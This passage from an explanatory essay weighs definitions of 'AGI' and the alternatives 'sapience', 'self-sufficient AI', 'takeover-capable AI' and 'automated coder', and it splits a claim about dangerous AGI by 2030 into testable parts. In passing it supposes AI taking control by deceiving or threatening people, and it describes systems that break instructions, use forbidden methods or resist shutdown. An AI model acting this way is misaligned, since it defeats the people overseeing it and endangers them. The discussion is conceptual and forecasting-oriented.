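4. Compare the ratings without adding them up, because a total would hide a definition's particular weaknesses.

Aguilera Briones tries this on an invented but familiar claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025:

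| What counts as success | Test | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison | Stability | Are the systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on tasks, as in many popular claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if people accept the chosen tasks |
| Replacing workers, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| A position on a grid, as in *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
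| A full set of human abilities, as in *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning, as Chollet proposes | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim sounds convincing because "a well-educated adult" suggests a demanding standard. But someone who counts only the tasks on which the machine wins can ignore its poor memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require the machine to match the adult across all ten abilities. Nobody can judge the claim until its supporters specify a definition, a comparison group, a set of tasks and a way to certify the result, so Aguilera Briones doesn't conclude that it is false.

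Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI would probably get the same answer, because he didn't list the tasks or say whose performance the AI had to match, and OpenAI would have been certifying its own success. The table's verdict on Chollet's definition relied on puzzles on which the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24%. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 might change that verdict, but not the definition.

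Recording who controls a definition is the most original part of the procedure. For example, public reports indicate that OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI under its agreement with Microsoft, until the companies added the panel of experts in 2025.

Aguilera Briones worries most about countries that regulate AI using definitions they had no part in writing. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. Such countries may not be able to write the standards that everyone uses, but they could train people to examine those standards and dispute the parts that don't suit their countries.

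Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The procedure is also more useful for ruling out bad definitions than for picking a good one, since the definitions by Hendrycks and Chollet got identical ratings even though they measure different things.

A more basic problem with defining the word is that people may not keep to the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours about a panel whose moderator had defined AGI very strictly. Some of the panellists apparently expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, but to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When Cotra questioned this, they asked what AGI really meant and said that we more or less have it already.

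### Replace it

A new term has no older meaning for people to return to. In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, Herd proposes "sapience" for AI that tests and improves its own understanding, knows what it is and what its situation is, and pursues goals. He would rather give up "AGI" than fight over it, because such fights usually fail and can turn people against AI safety. He considered "agentic AGI" but thought it left out active learning and awareness of context.

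"Sapience" explicitly includes agency, which "AGI" leaves unclear, but it also includes learning and self-knowledge. Herd doubts that developers can build these separately. If they can, people will argue about whether a system with goals but little self-knowledge is sapient, much as they now argue about AGI. Herd isn't sure that "sapience" is the best word.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes "self-sufficient AI" as an alternative. This means a population of AI systems, together with the machines they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build more data centres, so the term covers autonomy in practice as well as the breadth and skill this work requires.

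An AI system capable of self-sufficiency would still not count as self-sufficient if people still maintained the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after AI can run it, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years.

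The milestone also bears directly on human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually stop working too. But it would be a late warning. Cotra accepts that AI might take control earlier, while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by deceiving or threatening them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she suggests that weaker milestones may be more useful for policy, such as ones based on how many people a given number of AI systems would need and whether those people would have to be experts.

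Some people prefer "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger. The term doesn't imply that the AI would have to be far more intelligent than people, since a few well-chosen advantages might be enough, or that it would try to take over. Whether an AI is takeover-capable depends on how it would perform against human defences, so better computer security could make it less takeover-capable without any change to the AI. Cotra considered a similar milestone but found it more confusing than self-sufficiency, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

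In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) keeps the letters A, G and I but reads them as autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best human experts. He wants developers of systems that combine high levels of all three to be liable for any harm, even if they weren't careless, and makers of more limited tools to be protected from this liability.

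His reading of "AGI" separates three properties that most definitions combine, but none of the letters stands for agency. He assumes that a full AGI would plan and manage projects, so in practice it would have to be an agent while it worked. His category also depends on what people do after they buy a model. If a customer puts a general model in a scaffold and stops supervising it, the model could suddenly become part of an AGI, and a court would have to decide whether the developer or the customer had created it.

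Forecasters can also choose a much narrower milestone, such as the "automated coder" that the AI Futures Project tries to date. The table compares the five terms:

| Term | What it mainly names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sapience | Agency, active learning and self-knowledge | How skilled the system is and what people let it do |
| Self-sufficient AI | Autonomy in practice, across all the work that keeps AI running | Whether the AI would turn against people |
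| Takeover-capable AI | Performance at gaining power, compared with human defences | Whether the AI would try |
| Aguirre's AGI | Autonomy, generality and performance together | Whether the system would pursue goals beyond its task |
| Automated coder | Performance in one occupation | What the system can do outside that occupation |

Any of these terms could lose its meaning if companies used it in advertisements, as happened with "superintelligence". The narrow, slightly clumsy terms are probably safest, because few companies would advertise a product as "takeover-capable". But they are also the least suited to replacing "AGI", since each covers only part of what people want to discuss.

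### Keep it

Defenders of the word say it still marks a real difference between research aims. Some companies are trying to build a system that can do any intellectual work a clever person can, while others make image generators or programs that forecast the weather. "AI" covers all of them. Narrow systems still exist alongside large language models, so people still need a way to tell the two apart.

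Defenders of the word "AGI" don't think exaggeration is a good reason to give it up. Estate agents describe tiny flats as spacious, but people looking for a home still need the word "spacious". They add that keeping "AGI" doesn't stop anyone from discussing particular capabilities. If people rarely do so, this may be because the analysis is difficult, and dropping the word wouldn't make it easier.

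An undefined term works better for aims than for predictions and agreements. Someone can usefully say they are trying to get fit without deciding how far they need to run, but an insurer that promised a refund to every customer who "got fit" would soon face disputes over who qualified. A listener learns something from "OpenAI is trying to build AGI", even if OpenAI's staff disagree about the details. The listener learns much less from "OpenAI will build AGI by 2030", because two people can watch the same events and disagree about whether it came true. Toner makes a similar exception for "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become extremely powerful soon, because its vagueness is part of what makes it useful.

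### "AGI by 2030 would be dangerous"

Someone who says that AGI by 2030 would be dangerous might be making at least four claims about a future system. The figures below are examples, and a different speaker might choose others:

| | Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | By the end of 2030, one system will be able to attempt nearly every kind of work that people do at a computer. | It produces usable work in every field on a list that testers fixed in advance, including fields its developers didn't prepare it for. | Whole fields remain where it can do nothing useful. |
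| Performance | It will do at least 90% of this work as well as a typical professional. | Judges who don't know who did the work rate it as highly as that of professionals with the same time and tools. | It does brilliantly on exams but keeps making mistakes in ordinary jobs. |
| Agency | It will pursue a goal for weeks, and will sometimes break its instructions or resist shutdown to reach it. | It tries forbidden methods when they would help, and stops trying when testers make those methods useless. | It stays within its instructions even when breaking them would help and it has no reason to expect anyone to notice. |
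| Permitted autonomy | Companies will let it spend money and change computer systems for days without a person approving each step. | Contracts and access records show that customers give it these powers. | Laws or insurers require a person's approval, and companies comply. |

Evidence for one claim about an AI system may be of very little use in judging another. A perfect score on a mathematics test has no bearing on whether banks will let the system move money, and a record of following instructions doesn't show that it can do a lawyer's job.

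"Dangerous" needs a definition too. The speaker could mean that if all four claims are true, there is at least a 10% chance that the system will cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year by doing something nobody asked for. Reports of real incidents and simulated attacks would be evidence about this, as would tests of how quickly people could detect and stop the system's actions. Someone who worries about criminals instead could drop the condition that nobody asked for the action, since an obedient system could do the same damage on a criminal's orders.

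Separating the claims can also reveal a disagreement that the original sentence hides. Suppose that Amina and Ben give these probabilities, each on the assumption that the claims above it are true:

| | Amina | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 90% | 90% |
| Performance | 80% | 80% |
| Agency | 50% | 90% |
| Permitted autonomy | 90% | 50% |
| **All four** | **32%** | **32%** |

Amina and Ben would give the same probability for this kind of AGI by 2030. But Amina is unsure whether the system would break its instructions, so she would learn most from better tests of agency. Ben expects it to break them but is unsure whether companies would leave it unsupervised, so he would learn more from reading the companies' contracts.
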